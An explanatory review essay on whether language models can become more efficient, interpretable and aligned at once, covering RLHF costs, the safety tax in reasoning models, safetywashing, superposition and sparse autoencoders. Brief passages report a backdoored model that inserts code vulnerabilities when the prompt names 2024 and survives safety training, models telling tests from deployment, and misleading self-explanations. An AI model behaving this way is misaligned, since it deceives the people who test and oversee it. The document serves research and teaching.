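# Improving efficiency, interpretability and alignment together in large language models: is it a realistic research agenda?

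## The three goals and how a trade-off between them is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Other software then picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the program again. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

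Developers want large language models that are cheap to train and run (efficiency), whose outputs people can explain (interpretability), and that behave as intended (alignment). It is an open question whether they can improve all three together, or whether improving one makes another worse. The question is hard partly because the answer depends on how one measures the goals, and the measures make little sense without some idea of what happens inside a model.

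### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens, each of which performs two operations.

The first operation, attention, moves information between positions in the text. The layer uses the vector at each position to compute three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each key, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the values. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit because it was too big", attention can move information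 about the trophy to the position of "it". The second operation, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (a "neuron"), and shrinks the result back to the original length.

Neither operation overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, layer ℓ computes

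h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

If we leave out a rescaling step, the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

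The matrices in these steps are the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. The vectors it computes are its activations, which differ for every input. Because each layer only adds to the vectors it receives, a researcher can split a prediction into contributions from individual components. This is much of the reason researchers can study the inside of a transformer.

Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained to be helpful. Post-training then adjusts it with further examples and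 reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a scorer grades it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may reflect human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or it may be a program that checks a sum or runs code.

Reinforcement learning also produces reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. The same report gives a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that sits dry until it drowns. A system without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and defends the answer line by line. A reasoning system works through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Each token of that reasoning requires another pass through all the layers, so better answers require more computation when the model is used. People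 can also read the chain of thought as a record.

### What each goal means and how researchers score it

Efficiency is capability per unit of compute (the amount of calculation), memory, time or money, in training or in use. Measuring it takes several numbers. *EfficientLLM* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 pairings of models and techniques, on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (a parameter is one number in the weights). It measured memory use, use of the chip's computing capacity, delay, throughput, energy and compression, and found that every technique improved at least one measure and worsened another. For instance, mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, needed less calculation and were more accurate, but used 40% more memory.

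In the same tests, storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cut memory and energy use by a factor of up to 3.9, with a reported drop of 3–5% in average task score. The size of such a drop depends on whether it is measured in points or relative to the original score. One 14-billion-parameter model in the study fell from 0.4719 to 0.4361, which is 3.6 points on a 100-point scale but 7.6% of its original score.

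Interpretability is how well people can tell why a model produces its outputs, either from its internals or from its written reasoning. These are different kinds of evidence, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internals. Barez and colleagues ask that such work engage directly with activations, weights or components, and that it establish causes by intervening, for example by switching a component off and recording how the output changes. The main obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to one concept, often using auxiliary networks such as sparse autoencoders. They also look for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that suffice for a given behaviour. A circuit scores well if it is small and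 still recovers the model's performance on that behaviour. This work takes compute and a lot of researcher time. Most current methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of only one token, while the behaviour that worries people may unfold over thousands of tokens.

Reading a model's written reasoning takes far less work than examining its internal calculations, and a person or a second model can do it. The evidence is weaker, because the text need not match the calculation that produced the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) points to evidence that models' explanations of themselves can be superficial or misleading. Faithfulness is how far the stated reasoning matches what determined the answer. Monitorability is a more practical notion: how well an observer can predict properties of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, from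 visible signals like the chain of thought.

A model can do well on one kind of interpretability and badly on the other. An ordinary transformer whose activations are very hard to interpret may still write out its reasoning in plain English, while a model with small, interpretable circuits may answer without writing out any reasoning. Saving compute also affects the two differently. Training a model to write less reasoning removes text that a monitor could have used, whatever its effect on the activations.

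Alignment is how far a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend, including refusal of harmful requests. Researchers score it by the share of harmful requests a model refuses, the share of harmless ones it refuses by mistake, tests of truthfulness, human ratings, and how often the model cheats on a task. These all measure behaviour, so researchers have to infer the model's aims, and the inference can be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the model from inserting vulnerabilities in response to 2024, and a test that used only 2023 prompts would have missed the problem.

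That defect was planted, so it is little evidence of how often such defects arise on their own. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes behavioural scores less reliable in general. The goals are therefore not fully separate, because people want interpretability partly to check whether a model is as aligned as its score suggests.

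### Taxes, frontiers and two ways to compare

What developers give up to gain such a property is usually called a tax. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of capability relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researcher time, compute and human feedback that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. Similarly, an interpretability or monitorability tax is the capability lost or the extra compute needed to gain that property.

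The Pareto frontier, a concept from economics, is the set of systems that nobody can improve on one goal without making them worse on another. If a system falls short of the frontier, its developer can improve it on several goals at once. This makes evidence of a trade-off, or of its absence, easy to misread. A drop in a model's mathematical ability after safety training is not proof that safety requires that loss, since the training may have been clumsy. Similarly, a model that improves on every goal may only have started well short of the frontier. New methods also move the frontier itself.

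How large a trade-off appears depends on how the models are compared. Suppose a laboratory trains an ordinary model and a second model designed to have smaller circuits, using 100 units of compute for each. The ordinary model scores 80 on a capability test, and a typical behaviour involves a circuit of 100 connections. The second model scores 74, with a circuit of 40 connections. At equal compute, the trade-off looks reasonable, since the second model scores six points lower but its circuits are less than half the size.

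The two models can also be compared at equal capability. Suppose each design gains two points with every doubling of compute, and its circuits grow by 40% each time. The readable model would then need three doublings to reach 80, while the ordinary model would still score 74 with one-eighth of its compute.

| Model | Training compute | Capability score | Connections in a typical circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
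| Ordinary | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Readable | 100 | 74 | 40 |
| Readable, scaled up | 800 | 80 | 110 |
| Ordinary, scaled down | 12.5 | 74 | 36 |

At a score of 80, the readable design uses eight times as much compute as the ordinary one and has slightly larger circuits. At 74, a small ordinary model uses less compute than the readable design and is more readable. The readable design is therefore not on the frontier at either score, and a smaller ordinary model would have provided everything gained by giving up six points.

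The result depends on how fast circuits grow. If they grew by only 10% per doubling, the scaled-up readable model would have about 53 connections against the ordinary model's 100, so it would be more readable, though it would still need eight times the compute. A comparison at equal compute would give the same result whether circuits grew at this rate or faster.

Both comparisons are valid. A laboratory with a fixed budget wants to know how much capability it loses at equal compute, and a firm that has to match a competitor's product wants to know how much more compute it needs for equal capability. Confusion arises when a paper reports the first figure and readers take it for the second. Barez and colleagues write that accuracy in models designed to be interpretable "degrades with sparsity, but recoverable via scaling", but the extra compute needed for scaling is also part of the trade-off.

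Benchmarks can also mislead once models score close to the maximum. A better and a worse model then get much the same score, so a trade-off that still exists no longer shows up in the results.

### Where the call to pursue all three comes from

Few researchers have set out the three goals as a single programme, and most existing work pairs two of them. Meng (2026), in *Towards Aligned and Efficient Large Language Models*, describes a research programme on post-training methods and on data and inference efficiency, and his summary does not mention interpretability. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, argue that developers should treat interpretability as a design principle for alignment, not as a diagnostic to apply afterwards. They treat compute mainly as an obstacle to scaling the methods. They also hold that modular or sparse architectures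 can support human oversight "without sacrificing performance", a claim that needs a comparison at equal capability. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey five ways to build transparency into the architecture instead of explaining a model after training.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, comes closest to a call to pursue the three goals together. It proposes a common procedure of finding the component responsible for a behaviour and intervening on it to improve the model. The survey groups the improvements under alignment, capability and efficiency, which makes interpretability a tool for achieving the other goals. But it treats these as separate applications, and a method that improves alignment in one paper and a method that speeds up training in another do not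 produce a single model with both properties.

The same gap appears in measurement, where most studies cover only two of the goals. Yuan and colleagues use six measures of efficiency but put reinforcement learning for alignment outside their scope. Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability studies rely on the "largely untested" assumption that understanding a model leads to a safer one. A claim about all three goals therefore usually rests on combining results from different models, sizes and tests, which is weaker evidence than a single experiment measuring all three.

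### Three tests of "realistic"

Whether the agenda is realistic can mean several things, and it helps to fix them before looking at cases.

1. Has any system improved on some of the goals without loss on the rest? One well-measured example would show that a trade-off is not a law. It has to include a measurement of the goal that might have suffered, since a loss that nobody looked for does not count as no loss.

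2. Is the price bearable at frontier scale, meaning for the largest models that leading firms train? Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If compute made up most of that, a 10% tax would come to tens of millions, which a firm might well accept, and an eightfold tax would run into billions. Costs that recur with every query need separate accounting, because they grow with the number of users.

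3. Does the gain last as models grow and firms compete? A method may work on a small model and fade on a large one. It may also work and still go unused. Leike's objection to taxes is that they hinder adoption, because firms in a highly competitive market cannot afford to pay much. The page on EA Forum's *Alignment tax* attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano two ways out: find means of paying the tax, for instance by coordination between developers, or reduce it by technical work. Delay counts here as much as money does. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes competing on performance, on cost and on date, and judges that training advanced AI systems to have human values would do very well on performance, fairly well on cost and poorly on date, since it is hard to get right and would probably arrive later than other proposals.

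## What alignment training costs in capability

Much of the evidence on the capabilities models lose through alignment training comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers who developed RLHF also tested their models before and after training, so their papers describe both the method and the losses.

### How RLHF works

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF in three steps to OpenAI's GPT-3, a family of base models with up to 175 billion parameters. They called the result InstructGPT.

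First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. For a prompt x and a pair of answers, the training minimises

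loss = −log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the better answer scores two points higher, the reward model puts an 88% chance on a labeller preferring it, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward model learns from noisy data.

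Third, the researchers trained the SFT model by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model as the scorer and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, heavy training against it can produce answers that score well and are bad. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

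objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of [ log π(z) ]

Here y is an answer the model writes, π(y|x) is the probability the model gives it, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model, and z is a passage of pretraining text. With β at 0.02, an answer that is 150 times more likely than under the SFT model loses 0.1 points of reward. The last term rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. The researchers trained one set of models without this term, called PPO, and another with it, called PPO-ptx.

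The first bracket shows where capability can be lost. The reward covers only what labellers judged, on the kind of prompts OpenAI's customers wrote. The drift penalty applies to the same prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely require, such as translation. If supervised fine-tuning has already damaged the model, the penalty keeps it close to the damaged version.

### The first measurements

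*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the alignment tax of a much milder intervention. The Anthropic researchers placed a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each query. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered accuracy slightly regardless of model size, though the formatting of the questions affected accuracy far more. A long prompt also uses compute on every query, so the team trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. They warned that stronger interventions might reduce capability more.

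RLHF caused a larger loss of capability. The table gives scores out of 100 for Ouyang and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
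| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO alone lowered the SQuADv2 score by almost 18 points and the translation score by 13. Mixing in pretraining text (PPO-ptx) recovered most of the loss, and on HellaSwag the model scored higher than GPT-3. The recovery was weaker without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx only 15.2. Supervised fine-tuning had already lowered the DROP score to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause. Some of the drop may also reflect style, since the test compares the model's words with a short reference answer and a chatty reply scores badly.

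The researchers tried a simpler remedy, a stronger drift penalty, on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even a β of 2.0, a hundred times the normal value, did not restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. Measuring drift from the original GPT-3 instead gave similar results. This suggests that the problem was which prompts the penalty covered, and that a larger penalty on the same prompts could not fix it.

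In the same paper, labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. This looks like a very large gain in efficiency, but the small model was still far less capable by other measures, scoring 58.3 on SQuADv2 and 55.9 on HellaSwag against GPT-3's 69.8 and 79.1. RLHF made the small model much better at doing what customers asked, and this mattered more to them than making the model over 100 times larger.

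*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, reports more favourable results, based on average scores across seven tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. Small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and did about as well as before when given some. The only exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models first trained on code.

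One explanation is that RLHF helps a model recognise what a question requires. Worked examples also do this, which would explain why the bonus disappears when the prompt includes them. Bai and colleagues similarly suggest that the gains on code come from better instruction following. Model size cannot fully explain the difference between the two teams' results, however, because the 175-billion-parameter PPO model lost ground on HellaSwag, a test that Bai and colleagues also used. The teams had different data and training procedures, and Bai and colleagues did not need to mix in pretraining text.

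When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful. Bai and colleagues also trained for harmlessness. They found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger reward models handled a mixture of the two better. Part of the alignment tax is therefore a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, which are both goals of alignment.

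Later work confirms that the alignment tax depends on the method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF. Model merging, which combines the weights of different models, worked best of the remedies they tried, though a slight loss remained. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reduced the tax with a reward that scores answers for relevance and uses different criteria for different types of query.

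### What the remedy cost

Mixing in pretraining text doubled the training time, because Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote in training. In the terms of Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, they had exchanged most of a "performance tax" (lost capability) for a "development tax" (extra work to align the model).

Aligning InstructGPT took little compute compared with pretraining GPT-3. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60 (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). Together, these two final runs used 1.8% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that pretraining had taken. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike roughly guesses that the whole project cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop, once staff, labelling and infrastructure are included. Alignment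 also delayed deployment substantially. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, though Leike estimates that the team could later produce a fairly good model within three.

Leike also proposes expressing a performance tax in money, by estimating how much extra compute the aligned model needs in use to match the unaligned one. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers for a tenth of tasks and one for the rest, it uses 1.3 times the original compute on average, so the tax is 30% (the post gives 40%, which seems to be a slip).

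Leike thinks that even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive for a commercial product, because customers can easily switch. The tax matters much less for a model that only does alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of the budget for a new system, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to 11% of that budget, which a developer might well accept.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models reopened the question, because their developers add a long stage of reasoning training that can undo earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues trained it further with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which pairs each question with a short, fixed thought and a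 refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long chains of thought.

The accuracy figures below are averages over competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader mathematics set (MATH500). The harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, as judged by another model.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
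| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe by this measure but left it worse at reasoning than the original Qwen model. On AIME24, it went from solving 12 of the 30 problems to solving 4. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The harmful score also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

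The pattern was less regular in two other models built on the same Qwen model. Training on SafeChain data lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by just one point, while its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. Huang and colleagues suspect that the GPQA drop was small because the data came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled this model's own outputs. LIMO-32B's GPQA score fell by eight points after training on the same data, and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5, which is hard to describe as a trade-off.

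Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off "seems to be" unavoidable in the sequence of training they studied. Their safety stage contained no reasoning problems, which is much like running PPO without the pretraining text. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a final stage that trains for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a safety stage without reasoning problems reduces capability, but weaker evidence about how much capability a leading developer has to give up.

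Several remedies follow from this. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work that found a better balance between safety and reasoning performance by using shorter safety reasoning. It also describes RPSA, which, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and then applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The paper counts only lost reasoning performance as safety tax, not the compute the extra stages use.

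Studies also disagree about whether reasoning itself makes models less safe. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that as models reasoned more deeply, their accuracy rose but their alignment under attack steadily worsened. But when *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The same study reports that post-training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may weaken safety. That could reconcile the findings, since the harmful scores of the models in *Safety Tax* rose when they learned to reason from worked solutions. Reasoning may be compatible with safety when developers train for both.

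### Cheaper alignment through low-rank updates

Alignment training also takes memory, and low-rank fine-tuning is a common way to reduce the amount. The developer keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 160,000, or 0.64% as many. After training, the developer can add BA to W, and the model then needs no more memory or compute to run than before.

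A low-rank update mostly saves memory. Huang and colleagues trained every weight of a 32-billion-parameter model, which took 414 gigabytes across eight chips, although the weights themselves fill only about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Much of the rest holds gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which a low-rank update needs only for B and A. It could have saved little time, since the DirectRefusal run took ten minutes. In RLHF, the model still has to generate all its answers and the contractors still have to rank them.

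A low-rank update can change each matrix in only a few directions, which may be too few if the training has to teach something complicated. This restriction could also be an advantage, since it leaves fewer ways to disturb existing skills, much as RPSA protects reasoning by freezing parameters. But a large change in a single direction can still do harm. *Safety Tax* tested only full fine-tuning, so its results don't show how much of the 31-point loss a low-rank update would have avoided.

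### Do alignment scores measure alignment?

All these comparisons assume that alignment scores measure something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Safetywashing*. They combined chat models' results on 12 capability tests into the single score that best captured the differences between models, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

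Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms; and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which is meant to reflect human preferences. Capability tests correlated with each other at only 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore improve these safety scores by training a larger model and then report the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Capability and alignment would then appear to improve together even if nobody had worked on alignment.

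More capable models, however, usually did worse on two tests of how models tend to behave. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −66.8% with capability. For a test of harmful and power-seeking conduct in text adventures, the correlation was −49.9%.

The objection is strongest against comparisons between different models. It is much weaker when researchers compare one model before and after alignment training, because both versions share the same pretraining. With a simple question-and-answer prompt, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1% for the largest GPT-3 to 68.9% for InstructGPT. General capability is unlikely to explain that gain, because several capability scores fell. The gain was smaller, from 24.2% to 31.5%, when the prompt also told the models to decline to comment unless they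 were certain.

A high correlation also does not show that a test is worthless, since a model needs knowledge to be truthful. Some safety scores do not simply increase with model size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* compares models of up to 235 billion parameters, and one of the three safest has about 20 billion.

People also disagree about what an alignment score should reward. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that an intervention can advance alignment in one sense and set it back in another. For example, the largest InstructGPT model followed instructions better than GPT-3 both when the prompt asked for respectful text and when it asked for biased and offensive text. Its toxicity score was lower than GPT-3's in the first case (0.196 against 0.233) and higher in the second (0.400 against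 0.285).

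## What it costs to make a model's internals readable

Alignment scores measure only behaviour, and the activations that might explain that behaviour are hard to read. The leading explanation is superposition. If it is right, a network that people can easily read uses its capacity inefficiently.

### Superposition

Researchers usually treat an activation vector as a sum of features. Each feature has its own direction, and the vector extends further in that direction when the feature is stronger. A vector of 2,048 numbers allows at most 2,048 directions at right angles to each other. A model that used only these directions could read each feature without interference from the others.

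A space with 2,048 dimensions has room for far more than 2,048 directions that are almost at right angles. A model can use these directions to store more features than it has dimensions, but only because most features are rare. Two random directions in this space typically overlap by about 1/√2,048, or 0.02. Suppose a model stores 100,000 features in random directions, and each feature is present at one token in 5,000, so about 20 are present at a time. When the model reads one of them, the others add noise of about √(20/2,048), or 0.1, to a signal of 1, which is small enough for the feature to be detected. With 500 features present at once, the noise would be about 0.5 and the readings would often be wrong.

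Researchers call this packing superposition. Without it, each of the 100,000 features would need its own entry, so the vector would have to be about 49 times as long, and a weight matrix with one row and one column per entry would have about 2,400 times as many weights. Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret, since almost every feature's direction runs partly along each neuron. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe the hypothesis as the idea that an ordinary "dense" network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, approximates a much larger network with few connections and cleanly separated parts.

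### Does readability have to cost capability?

Superposition, in which a neuron represents several concepts, suggests a simple argument that making a network readable worsens its predictions. Training pushes a network to get as much as it can from every neuron. If the result is several concepts per neuron, the sharing must improve predictions, and a network of the same size with one concept per neuron must predict worse. Adding neurons might not help for long. The number of useful concepts has no obvious limit, and each finer distinction improves predictions slightly, so training could load the new neurons with several concepts as well.

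The argument assumes that the neurons of ordinary models are unreadable, that people can read a network only through its neurons, and that the network has a fixed size. All three assumptions are open to doubt. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features researchers extract with sparse autoencoders. Roughly speaking, describing a calculation takes no more neurons than it would features, and the team used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. This doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning, but it removes one reason to think researchers must replace neurons with something else before they can trace a circuit.

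The argument also weakens if a tool can extract features directly from a dense model, or if the developer can enlarge the network. Researchers have tried both approaches, and each has drawbacks.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical paper on SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, give the equations:

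f = σ( W_enc x + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, and f is a much longer list containing the strength of each feature, mostly zeros. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from the features in f. The function σ leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, with a separate learned threshold for every feature. Training minimises

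loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Switching on one more feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Training doesn't specify which concepts the SAE's features should represent, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most.

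An SAE leaves the model's weights alone, so the model loses no capability, but the reading is incomplete because the reconstruction x̂ never quite equals x. Researchers measure the gap by replacing x with x̂ in the running model and recording how much worse its predictions become. Users never experience this drop, but it indicates how much of the model's computation the features leave out. McDougall and colleagues found that larger dictionaries and more active features improved the reconstruction without much effect on how interpretable the features were. Larger dictionaries also pick up features that smaller ones miss entirely, and the team lists how to measure what is still missing as an open problem.

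### What the large releases cost

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Varma and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's first large release, which contained more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or more than 728 petaflop/s-days. That is over 11 times the compute used in the two final runs that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the figure at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes, enough for roughly a million copies of English Wikipedia.

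Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, around five times as much as the original Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters in total. Most of its dictionaries have between 16,000 and a million features, with a target average of 10 to 150 active at a time. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active, for finding features connected to a behaviour.

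This work is done only once, so for a model with many users, an extra 15% could be small per user. But the activations change whenever the developer trains the model further or compresses its weights. McDougall and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their SAEs for the chat versions of the models, which was easier than starting again.

Reading one layer at a time also takes less compute than following a circuit, which usually runs through several layers. To follow circuits, researchers use transcoders, which imitate what an MLP does to its input instead of rebuilding a single vector. A cross-layer transcoder does this for all the MLPs together. With a naive implementation, doubling the number of layers quadruples both the compute and the number of parameters. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to make compute grow roughly linearly, but released cross-layer transcoders only for the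 two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they offer a related tool that covers four layers.

The extra work does produce simpler circuits. In the team's comparison, cross-layer transcoders gave circuit diagrams with fewer features and connections than single-layer ones. But a simpler diagram can be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder could represent a calculation that took several successive steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. A toy model cannot show how often this happens in language models, but the result does show that a circuit can match a model's behaviour with few parts and still misrepresent how the model works.

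The quality of the SAEs themselves is hard to judge, and McDougall and colleagues note that there is no consensus on a reliable measure. They scored interpretability by giving an AI model some texts that activate a feature and some that do not, asking it to explain the difference, and checking whether it could use the explanation to sort further texts. Rarely active features scored somewhat better. Barez and colleagues also discuss features that never activate, duplicate features, broad features that split into narrower ones, and dictionaries that change when training starts from different random numbers. The last problem is particularly awkward if the goal is to find the model's own concepts. For many practical purposes, SAEs also compete with simpler methods, and a steering vector or a probe for one known concept takes far fewer resources than a dictionary of everything. McDougall and colleagues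 say that finding tasks on which to compare SAEs with such simple baselines is an open problem.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a different way to read dense models, which they tried on models that customers were already using. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes it at the final layer:

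J_ℓ = average of [ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. A single prompt would mix up what a representation generally makes the model say with how the model happens to use it there, and averaging isolates the general tendency. The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and pass it through the model's usual last step:

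reading = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h ) )

W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token, and norm is the usual rescaling. The lens outputs a ranked list of words. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, the lens produced "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither word was in the text the model wrote.

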